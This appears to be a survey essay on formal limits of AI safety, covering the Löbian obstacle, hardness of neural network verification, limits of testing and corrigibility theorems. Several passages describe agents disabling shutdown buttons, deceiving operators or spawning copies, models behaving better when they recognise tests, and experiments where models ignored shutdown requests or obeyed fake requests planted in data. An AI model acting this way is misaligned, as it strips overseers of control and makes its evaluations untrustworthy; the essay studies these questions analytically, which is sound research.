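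Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also describes parametric polymorphism, which lets every generation use the same system. In outline, the system has a symbol κ for a whole number whose value the axioms don't specify, and a rule that if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1. Each agent acts only when it can prove that its action will keep things safe for κ more steps. Building a successor uses one step, so the first agent then needs safety for only κ − 1 more. The rule lets it conclude this because the successor will act only on a proof of safety for κ steps. The successor can approve a third agent in the same way, and so on indefinitely.

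The rule causes no contradiction, because κ might be 0, in which case the rule does nothing. But for the same reason the agent can't prove that κ is at least 1, so the argument doesn't give it a guarantee for any definite number of steps. Weaver calls the paper's constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", and he doubts that the problem as it stands has a standard solution.

Weaver's own proposal adds a second notion, "assertible", which roughly means having a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that everything it proves is assertible, but it can't infer that an assertible statement is true, so it avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem. Agents may then act on assertible statements as well as proved ones. This resolves the case of the assistant, but an agent that wants to hand over control still needs unspecified numbers much like κ.

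He also proved that one of the properties Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had hoped for is impossible. They wanted a system that can infer "for every n, A(n)" from "for every n, A(n) has a proof". Take A(n) to be "proof number n is not a proof of 0 = 1". The system can show that each such statement has a proof, because either a mechanical check confirms it or the system is inconsistent and proves everything. If it could then conclude A(n) for every n, it would prove its own consistency.

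An agent can also trust its successors too easily. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses the Löbian obstacle alongside the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants somebody to press a button eventually. Each day it leaves the job to its successor, which it trusts to get the button pressed, and the successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. A good way around the obstacle must let an agent trust its successors without allowing this endless deferral.

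### Trust without proof

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces proof with probability. Its algorithm sets prices in an imaginary stock market where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. The prices must prevent any trading strategy that a polynomial-time program can produce from making unlimited profits with limited losses.

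If arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, such a market's price on day n for "arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches $1 as n grows. The same is true of stronger systems that can prove arithmetic consistent. A market that priced every system's consistency near $1 until someone found a contradiction could do this too, but Garrabrant and colleagues show that theirs also quickly gives a low price to the claim that an inconsistent system is consistent, even when the shortest contradiction is very long.

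Gödel's limit still has an effect, since the price of "arithmetic is consistent", covering proofs of any length, settles strictly between $0 and $1. But certifying a successor that will only ever produce proofs of limited length doesn't require the unlimited claim.

The market also learns to trust its own future prices. If it found out that it will later give a statement a probability above 70%, it would already give the statement a probability of about 70% or more. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this holds only if the market sees its future prices with limited precision. Suppose the statement is "tomorrow my probability for this statement will be below 50%". A reasoner that learned for certain that tomorrow's probability will be 50% or more would know that the statement is false, so it shouldn't adopt that probability. Blurring the future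 prices slightly removes this kind of paradox.

This trust has its own drawbacks. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical, doesn't make decisions, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. A developer judging a particular rewrite at a given time therefore has no limit on the error. Small risks also add up over many rewrites. If each of 1,000 changes has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, the chance that they are all safe is about 37%.

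Later work has mostly continued in this direction. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties, and the 2025 paper sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a reasoner could plausibly trust itself if it revised its estimates in response to arguments weaker than proofs, although nobody yet knows in detail how such a reasoner would work. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

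### The obstacle as a barrier

The Löbian obstacle resembles the relativization barrier. A relativizing proof about P and NP fails because the same reasoning would work with an oracle that makes its conclusion false. The agent's argument for its successor fails similarly, because it uses only the fact that the successor relies on proofs in S. The argument would therefore work for any statement A, and by Löb's theorem S would then prove every A, including false ones. Both results leave the original question open. The successor may be safe, and a more detailed analysis of its code may show that it is.

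Williams got past relativization and algebrization with a cleverer proof from the ordinary axioms of mathematics, but a consistent S cannot prove its own soundness, however clever the proof. Every way around the Löbian obstacle adds an assumption, weakens the conclusion, or gives up certainty. The obstacle also limits what the agent can prove from its own axioms, while its developers can assume that S is sound. In these respects it looks more like a class-relative impossibility, which applies to agents that act only on proofs in a single system.

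Löb's theorem unconditionally rules out S proving itself sound. But it rules out only one kind of argument that a particular successor is safe, so "analysis-relative barrier" is the right term in that case. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem, which is not a barrier of this kind, correctly shows that for some rules of self-modification no algorithm can predict the outcome for every program, but an agent that can refuse a change doesn't need such an algorithm.

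How much the obstacle matters in practice depends on how developers build self-modifying systems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objected in 2014 that AI owed its recent successes to statistical learning rather than logic. Löb's theorem doesn't constrain a neural network that chooses its actions without proving anything. If developers do use proofs to control such a network, they can keep the proof checker fixed. The obstacle is hard to avoid only for an agent that has to approve changes to its own standards of proof.

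## Hardness of checking networks and the limits of finite testing

The undecidability results for arbitrary programs do not apply to an ordinary neural network, which always halts. An algorithm can determine whether such a network ever gives a dangerous output, but running it may take far too long.

### Turning formulas into networks

Many networks consist of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input in one given range that produces an output in another, such as a patient's body weight that leads to a dose above 50 milligrams. The network is safe only if no such input exists, so proving it safe is a coNP problem.

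The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For "x or y", the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which is 0 if both variables are 0 and 1 otherwise. "Not x" becomes 1 − x. The network adds the results for all the clauses. For "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)", the total is 3 only if all three clauses are true, so finding an input that produces 3 means finding values that make the formula true. The full proof uses clauses with three variables, because formulas with two per clause are easy to solve.

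However, a network accepts inputs other than 0 and 1, and setting every variable to ½ gives every clause the value 1 for any formula. Katz and colleagues added a component to exclude such inputs. Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that this component does not exclude any value between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

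Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that the problem is in NP. A bad input shows that a network is unsafe, but it consists of real numbers, which might need endlessly many digits. Their certificate instead records whether each ReLU is on (passing its total through) or off (outputting 0). Once these states are fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a fast standard method, can be used to check whether any bad input fits them. So every unsafe network has a bad input short enough to write down.

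The problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights take only three values. It becomes easy if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. The number of on-off patterns to check grows from about a million with 20 ReLUs to about 2 × 10^90 with 300.

### Solvers that usually finish

Katz and colleagues nevertheless checked networks with 300 ReLUs. Their solver, Reluplex, begins without deciding which ReLUs are on, and splits the problem into two cases only when it has to. They tried it on 45 prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property they checked was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks it applied to, in about eight hours of computing and 52,080 splits. After it had split on about 10%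 of the ReLUs, the bounds it had derived often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

Reluplex timed out on four networks for one property and on the only network tested for another. In another case, it found a situation where a network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table that the network was meant to replace, and the developers planned to retrain that network. All of these outcomes are consistent with NP-completeness, which concerns only the worst case.

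Other tools calculate with ranges. Take the expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), where x lies between 0 and 1. Each ReLU lies between 0 and ½, so adding the ranges shows only that the total lies between 0 and 1. The real maximum is ½, but this bound is too loose to prove even that the total stays below 0.6. If the tool splits the range of x at ½, one of the two ReLUs is always 0 in each half, so the total is at most ½ in both halves, which proves that it stays below 0.6.

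A tool called α,β-CROWN combines refined versions of both steps. It bounds each unit by linear functions instead of fixed numbers, adjusts those functions to tighten the bounds, and splits the problem where the bounds are still too loose. It won the annual contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for running out of time, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer, so entrants have good reason to keep their tools sound even if the tools then fail to answer some problems. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

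Rounding is a further difficulty, because verifiers usually treat arithmetic as exact while computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee Reluplex's soundness because it used rounded arithmetic itself. In the 2026 contest, the organisers reran every claimed counterexample on one fixed software version, but they warn that an input very close to the boundary may count as a violation on one system and not on another.

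### Transformers that check a counter

Language models are transformers, in which attention layers let each position in a text draw on information from other positions. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simplified kind where each position takes information from only one other position per layer, the one with the highest score. They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves this problem even if P equals NP. This impossibility is unconditional for methods that must handle every transformer of this kind and texts of any length.

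The proof uses small transformers that accept only very long texts. Suppose a text must list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, each followed by a letter and a separator. At each separator, an attention layer finds the previous separator and checks that the number has gone up by one. Adding one digit to the numbers doubles the length of the list but makes the transformer only slightly larger.

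Bergsträßer and colleagues then stack such lists in rows and have the transformer compare each symbol with the one in the same column of the row before. The rows can record each step of a computation on a machine with exponentially many memory cells. For a transformer whose size is polynomial in n, the shortest text it accepts can have at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. At n = 9 that is about 10^154, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

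No deployed model will receive such a text, because every language model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. If the window's length is at most polynomial in the model's size, a bad text is again a short certificate, because anyone can check it by running the model on it. Deciding whether a bad text exists is then in NP, as is the corresponding problem for ReLU networks.

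Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for other kinds of transformer that can't encode such large counters. They show that the problem drops to NEXP if each position looks only backwards and, when several positions tie for the highest score, uses the earliest. That is still intractable in the worst case. They also say that practical verification of transformers remains largely out of reach. This obstacle is unsolved, but their theorem does not show that it must remain so.

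### Safe networks and error rates

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes much broader claims, including that machine learning can never produce perfectly safe AI. One of its arguments is that checking a system's safety is coNP-complete. For any formula with m variables, Yao constructs a system that reads m bits and behaves safely if and only if they make the formula true. The system is safe on every input exactly when the formula is true under every setting of its variables, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

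This reduction is correct. Yao also claims that the problem stays as hard when a small error rate is acceptable, but the proof covers only error rates below 1 in 2^m. A system that reads m bits has 2^m possible inputs, so an error rate that low allows no bad inputs.

Yao argues that high-stakes systems need an error rate of at most one in a billion, and that this limit falls within the hard region for sufficiently complex systems. But the proof covers this limit only when m is at most 29, because for larger m one in a billion is no longer below 1 in 2^m. With 29-bit inputs, a computer can try all 537 million of them. For larger m, about three billion random tests can distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails more than once in a billion inputs, although deciding exactly which side of the limit a borderline system falls on may still be hard.

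Yao's other claim about finding safe systems is that the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero, just as a line has no area within a plane. If so, choosing weights at random would practically never give a safe network. In the proof, Yao defines a safety margin, counts a network as safe if its margin is at least ε, and points out that some change to the weights will reduce the margin.

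But according to the same proof, the margin varies continuously with the weights, which contradicts the conclusion if any network has a margin above ε. Any small enough change to that network's weights leaves it safe, so the safe settings fill a region with positive volume. For example, suppose a network controls a drug pump and outputs b + wx milligrams, where x lies between 0 and 1. Every choice of b and w between 0 and 25 keeps the dose at or below 50 milligrams, and those choices fill a square.

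Yao's simulation also counts against the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear systems, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Finding one by random picking would take only about 270 attempts on average, and training doesn't pick at random.

Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI system will search out edge cases, may behave well only during tests, and could do irreversible harm with a single failure. These are good reasons to want a guarantee that covers every input, but the hardness theorems concern the worst case over networks as well as inputs. Reluplex covers every input in the range it checks, including any that an adversary would choose, and it often finishes because most networks people give it are not the hardest ones.

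Yao's argument is stronger if someone might deliberately make a system hard to check. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient filter outside the model can reliably separate harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones.

### Two theorems and a trilemma

Agarwal combines the hardness of verification with the limits of testing. The first theorem is that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable, meaning it can't always finish in polynomial time. For ReLU networks, this relies on Katz and colleagues' result and the assumption that P ≠ NP. For systems that can run any program, it relies on Rice's theorem, but Agarwal accepts that deployed language models aren't such systems because their context windows and precision are limited. The second theorem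 is that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete.

Agarwal concludes that an alignment verifier can have any two of the three properties but not all three. The table shows what is lost with each choice.

| Properties kept | Property given up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and completeness | Tractability | An exact solver such as Reluplex, which may take exponential time |
| Soundness and tractability | Completeness | A quick calculation with ranges, which may fail to certify a safe network |
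| Completeness and tractability | Soundness | A verifier that approves every system |

Agarwal also puts common alignment tests in the last row. One example is scoring a system with a reward model, a network trained to predict people's preferences. These tests are complete only in the sense that every system above the required score passes. An aligned system can still score badly, so in practice the tests give up some completeness too.

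Both theorems conclude that no verifier can have all three properties. Agarwal calls them independent because their proofs use different assumptions, and claims that the second would hold even if P equalled NP. The second proof starts from the fact that a fast verifier can query only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned one give identical outputs on all of them. The verifier therefore gives both systems the same verdict, and if it is sound it must reject both.

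### Nine queries and a cut-off

Agarwal illustrates this with a simple system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system is aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, which means θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06.

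A verifier's n queries divide the range of θ into n + 1 gaps, at least one of which is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. Agarwal places the cut-off between aligned and misaligned systems in the middle of that gap. All systems with θ strictly inside the gap give the same outputs on every query, so a sound verifier must reject them all. The aligned systems it wrongly rejects fill half the gap, a width of at least 1/(2(n + 1)).

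With nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, there are ten gaps of width 0.1, and the formula gives 1/20, or 0.05. The cut-off of 0.05 is the midpoint of the first gap. Every aligned system outputs 1 on all nine queries, but so does a misaligned one with θ = 0.07. A sound verifier that makes these queries therefore can't certify any aligned system.

A verifier that knows the cut-off needs only one query, at x = 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, θ is at least 0.05 and the verifier rejects the system. That rejection is wrong only when θ is exactly 0.05, so the set of wrongly rejected values has width zero, compared with 0.05 for the nine evenly spaced queries.

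Agarwal's formula therefore depends on moving the cut-off to a place that is bad for the verifier after it has fixed its queries. In practice, a verifier must know what counts as aligned before it can give a verdict, and can choose its queries accordingly.

Even a verifier that learns the cut-off only at the end can do better than the formula allows if it chooses each query after seeing the previous answer. It can query 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the output, and keep halving the range. Nine queries locate θ within an interval of width 1/512. The verifier then certifies the system if the whole interval lies at or below the cut-off, so the aligned systems it wrongly rejects have values of θ that span at most 1/512. Agarwal states the bound for all deterministic verifiers with n queries, but the proof covers only those that fix their queries in advance.

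A verifier that can read θ needs no queries, and the proof of the second theorem doesn't cover it. The impossibility therefore depends on what access the verifier has.

The claim about P and NP fails for the same reason. Sälzer and Lange showed that every unsafe ReLU network has a bad input with a short description, even when inputs can be any real numbers. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could read the weights and decide whether such an input exists, without trying inputs one at a time. This algorithm would be sound, complete and tractable for the properties that Katz and colleagues studied, on which Agarwal's first theorem relies. For a verifier that has the weights, the trilemma for these networks therefore depends entirely on P not equalling NP.

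Agarwal also trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A sound range calculation certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square but failed at 64% and above. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the second theorem, but a shortage of queries can't explain the failure, because the calculation uses the weights and covers every input in a box at once. The calculated ranges may have been too loose, or the network's output may fall below 0.5 somewhere, since it was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

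An exact check could settle which it was. Each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line through the square, and 32 lines divide it into at most 529 regions. The network is linear within each region, so a computer can quickly find its lowest output there.

The query-only theorem still matters for an outside auditor who can use a company's model but can't see its weights. For a large model, even an auditor who has the weights may not know how to draw conclusions from them. This difficulty comes from the current limits of interpretability research and verification tools, and Agarwal's theorem doesn't show that it is permanent.

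### What 3,000 tests can establish

An auditor who can only run tests can still estimate an upper limit on a system's failure rate by choosing the tests at random. Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests drawn from the same mix of situations it will meet in use. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of passing them all would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

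The 95% describes the testing procedure. If an auditor approves only systems that pass all 3,000 tests, a system that fails more than 0.1% of the time has at most about a 5% chance of being approved. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so it works even when there are infinitely many. This kind of testing replaces soundness with a small, known chance of approving a bad system, which Agarwal lists as one way to relax the trilemma.

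This kind of testing works well even for the threshold system that Agarwal uses to show the limits of queries. If the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, the system outputs 0 with probability θ. After 59 random inputs that all produce 1, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that θ is at most 0.05. A misaligned system with θ = 0.06 would pass about 3% of the time. However, the test would also usually reject aligned systems near the cut-off. One with θ = 0.04 would pass only about 9% of the time, while one with θ = 0.001 would pass about 94%.

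A failure rate of 0.1% may be far too high for a system in wide use. The number of tests needed to rule out a given failure rate is roughly three divided by that rate, so ruling out one in a million takes about three million tests, and ruling out one in a billion takes about three billion. At one test a second, three billion tests would take 95 years, or 35 days with 1,000 copies running at once. Yao points out that even with a failure rate of one in a billion, a system making 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days.

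Yao also argues that collecting enough examples of rare disasters is practically impossible. That is convincing if each example has to come from a real disaster. Developers can simulate situations much more easily, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is. Earlier versions of the aircraft system went through 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those had been random samples of real encounters and none had gone wrong, they would have put an upper bound of about two in a million on the failure rate. Katz and colleagues rightly objected that such testing can't prove the absence of faults, which is why they wanted a solver.

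The tests also have to be independent. 3,000 questions made by rewording 30 originals may provide little more evidence than the originals alone. A low average failure rate also offers little protection against someone who looks for failures on purpose. For example, a program with a secret 100-bit trigger will pass any realistic number of random tests, but an attacker who knows the trigger can make it fail every time.

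AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained further on texts describing how evaluations work refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that such knowledge can make a model look safer than it is. If a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, 3,000 clean results are almost no evidence of its failure rate in use, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

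## Corrigibility theorems and the assumptions they rest on

If tests can't establish that an AI system is safe, its developers may still be able to switch it off when something goes wrong. The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, describes an agent that would let them. It tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and it preserves its programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

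Most of the later theorems concern a narrower but still difficult goal. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

### A parcel sorter with an off switch

Suppose an agent earns one point for each parcel it sorts and maximises its expected points. It can sort 50 parcels before noon and 50 after. There is a 40% chance that its operators will press the shutdown button at noon. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 80 points. If it disables the button, which takes as long as sorting five parcels, it expects 95. The agent therefore disables the button, although nobody gave it a goal of survival.

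The operators could reward the agent for shutting down. If a shutdown at noon earns it 50 points, it expects 100 points whether or not they press the button, so it has no reason to spend time disabling the button. If a shutdown earns 80 points, the agent gets 130 by shutting down at noon and will try to press the button itself. The right reward also depends on how many points the agent could earn by continuing to work. If a second conveyor belt raises the afternoon's total to 100 parcels and the reward stays at 50, the agent expects 130 points if it leaves the button alone and 145 if it disables it.

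Armstrong proposed a correcting term that adjusts automatically, so that the agent is always indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Such an agent still falls short of the 2015 criteria. If the button breaks, the agent leaves it broken, because repairing it would take time and gain nothing.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley's First Theorem covers many more agents than those that maximise points. It concerns a moment when an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing or try to cause it. These actions change only the chance that someone presses the button, say to 40%, 10% and 90%. The theorem has six assumptions about the agent's preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible futures with a probability for each:

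1. Option Set Independence: its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which others are available.
2. Backward Induction: it predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and judges its present actions accordingly.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: if two futures differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button, it likes them equally.
4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between things it likes equally makes no difference to it.
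5. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. Better Chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Under these assumptions, an agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will reliably try to get the outcome it prefers.

The futures in which someone presses the button are the same after all three actions, except for the record of what the agent tried to do. By assumptions 3 and 4, the agent likes these futures equally, so we can label them all P. We can label the futures in which nobody presses the button U. Transitivity then lets us substitute any future for another with the same label.

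The agent thinks one step ahead, so it treats each action as a lottery between U and P, with a 90% chance of U if it prevents the pressing, 60% if it leaves the button alone and 10% if it causes the pressing. If it prefers U to P, Better Chances makes it prefer prevention to each of the other two actions. By Option Set Independence, it keeps these preferences when all three actions are available. Thornley also assumes that the agent never chooses an action if it prefers another available one, so it tries to prevent the pressing. If it instead prefers P to U, the same argument shows that it tries to cause the pressing.

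The theorem makes no prediction about an agent with no preference between U and P. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. It assumes Completeness, which means that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or likes them exactly equally. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it likes a short run with three facts exactly as much as a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. It can therefore like each long run exactly as much as at most one short run. With zero to five facts in each kind of run there are 36 pairs, and the agent can like both runs equally in at most six of them, so it has a preference in at least 30.

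The First Theorem assumes that manipulating the button takes no time or other resources, but in practice it usually does. The Third Theorem suggests that patient agents will manipulate it anyway. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts at its second step than 50 at its first will give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step. More patient agents will give up more, and Thornley argues that an agent without much patience isn't very useful.

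### What each design gives up

Thornley uses the theorems to search for designs. To be sure that an agent won't manipulate its button, we must be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Dropping some conditions looks unpromising, because an agent without Backward Induction can't think even one step ahead, and one without Better Chances can't act sensibly under uncertainty. Thornley doesn't see how dropping Transitivity or assumption 4 would help. Armstrong's correcting term drops Option Set Independence, and Thornley thinks this approach shows some promise despite its known failures.

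The most natural idea is to train an agent to dislike manipulating the button, which drops assumption 3. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. Developers can penalise the agent for blocking the button, but it could instead mislead its operators, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. It might learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training, and a patient agent might give up a lot to find others. Its aversion could also be too weak to resist an unusually good opportunity. These are good reasons for caution, but they concern what developers can't yet do or check, and no theorem shows that these limits are permanent.

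Thornley's own proposal drops Completeness. His agents satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), so they have no preference between futures of different lengths. Completeness isn't one of the First Theorem's six assumptions, so such an agent could satisfy all six and still have no preference between U and P. It would differ from an indifferent agent because a small bonus wouldn't create a preference. For example, it could lack a preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, and still lack one if a fourth fact made the short run better.

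A parcel sorter of this kind would compare its options separately for each possible length of the day. Disabling the button reduces the number of parcels it sorts from 50 to 45 if the day ends at noon, and from 100 to 95 in a full day. Disabling the button is worse in both cases, so the sorter leaves it alone.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, derive a version of Thornley's result from a different assumption, that a person's preferences about shutdown are independent of their preferences about the task. They then drop this assumption by making the preference about shutdown depend on the instruction, so a person who tells the agent to shut down prefers that it does. They also rank obedience above any amount of success at the task, so no number of parcels makes up for one evaded shutdown.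 This ranking violates the Archimedean property, which is roughly that enough of a lesser good can always outweigh a greater one. They acknowledge that an agent would find such preferences hard to learn from data.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, keeps all of Thornley's assumptions and tries to make the second half of the First Theorem useful. He would give an AI system the main goal of being shut down, with helping people as its next-best goal. The system would run in a weak inner sandbox (a restricted computing environment) inside a much stronger one, with the off switch between the two. Any dangerous ability should give the system a quick way to reach the switch. For example, developers could set up a website that shuts the system down when the system visits it, so a system that gained unrestricted web access would use the site to switch itself off. Conitzer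 admits that the idea is far from foolproof, since the system might do great damage on its way to shutdown. Developers might also keep strengthening the inner sandbox to get more work out of the system.

### Thorstad's reply

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad does not challenge Thornley's proof but asks what it implies about catastrophe. He compares an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to. Thornley's theorem describes preferences before anyone has made a request. Thorstad adds a step in which a person can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

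A shutdown request can change what an agent expects to happen if it carries on. Suppose the agent values continued operation at 100, shutdown at 0 and a disaster at −10,000, and thinks the chance of disaster is 0.01%. Carrying on is worth about 99. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth −405, and the agent prefers to shut down. It can satisfy all six of Thornley's assumptions and, as the theorem implies, it will now seek shutdown. Thorstad doesn't count this as a failure, because he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

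Earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on agents that learn people's preferences is based on the same idea. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such an agent always leaves a perfectly rational person in control. If the person makes mistakes, the agent leaves them in control only if it represents its own uncertainty about what they want.

An agent that respects people may also violate assumption 3 by preferring to obey a request rather than ignore it, even if everything that follows is the same.

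Thorstad concludes that the theorem alone doesn't show that useful agents would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe. That would also require agents to be badly confused about morality and human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. Thornley argues only for the much weaker claim that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want.

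Thorstad makes a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramar (2023). *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs perfectly in training. Suppose the agent meets a new situation where it can shut down or enter one of nine states that it can keep revisiting. For each reward function that favours shutdown, nine others swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states. If the agent is patient enough, all nine favour carrying on, so at most one reward function in ten favours shutdown.

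Thorstad replies that training also shapes behaviour in new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he objects to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from what most possible goals would favour.

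Thornley's concern still holds despite much of this. People want a shutdown button mainly for cases where alignment has failed, and both of Thorstad's routes to compliance rely on the agent caring about what people want. An urgent request might convince the parcel sorter that its operators expect a disaster, but it has no reason to stop unless the disaster would reduce the number of parcels it sorts.

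Corrigibility also requires more than obeying instructions. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models shutdown with two decisions by the AI system, one before a person gives an instruction and one after. A system that values obedience for its own sake may comply at the second decision but try at the first to prevent the instruction from being given.

### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad also argues that POST makes agents less useful. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds and to choose equally often between the available lengths of a game. In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. Suppose the agent can collect at most one coin in two steps and nine in five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects nine, while a perfectly neutral one presses it half the time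 and averages five.

Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for a game of the same length, so both agents get the maximum score. They acknowledge that this isn't what people usually mean by usefulness. If the long game offered 99 coins, the neutral agent would average 50. With two possible lengths, the neutral agent always gets at least half of the best total, but with ten it could get as little as about a tenth.

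Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail for evasion. He ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A POST agent likewise ignores the effect of its choices on how long it will run. Thornley wants this because it stops the parcel sorter from disabling its button.

In Thorstad's example, the agent can collect the extra coins only by delaying its shutdown, so a design meant to remove the motive for resisting shutdown has to give up some of those coins. If the operators wanted a longer game, they could extend it themselves. His criticism is more convincing for an agent that should decide how long to work, such as a research assistant judging whether an experiment needs another week.

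### Shutdown experiments

Experiments have not shown whether any AI model satisfies Thornley's assumptions. In a study of models from 2025, now mainly of historical interest, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that three models kept working after a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third, Grok 4. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven newer models by inserting shutdown requests into recorded software work. When the models could check whether a request was genuine, they failed to comply in 0% to 11.7% of tests, depending on the model and the type of work. The rate never exceeded 0.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol or Fable 5. Without the check, Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of requests on one benchmark, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests planted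 in data it was reading. A model's response therefore depends heavily on who seems to be asking, which fits Thorstad's account better than a fixed preference about the button. But some models kept working even after confirming that a request was genuine. The tests also gave models no chance to prevent a request, and covered only goals stated in the models' instructions.

### Nayebi's separate rewards

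*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves a different impossibility result, for agents that maximise a single stream of rewards. It uses a five-part version of the 2015 criteria, in which the agent must also not cause its own shutdown and must build only successors that accept shutdown. The agent discounts future rewards, so a reward one step ahead is worth γ times the same reward now, with γ between 0 and 1.

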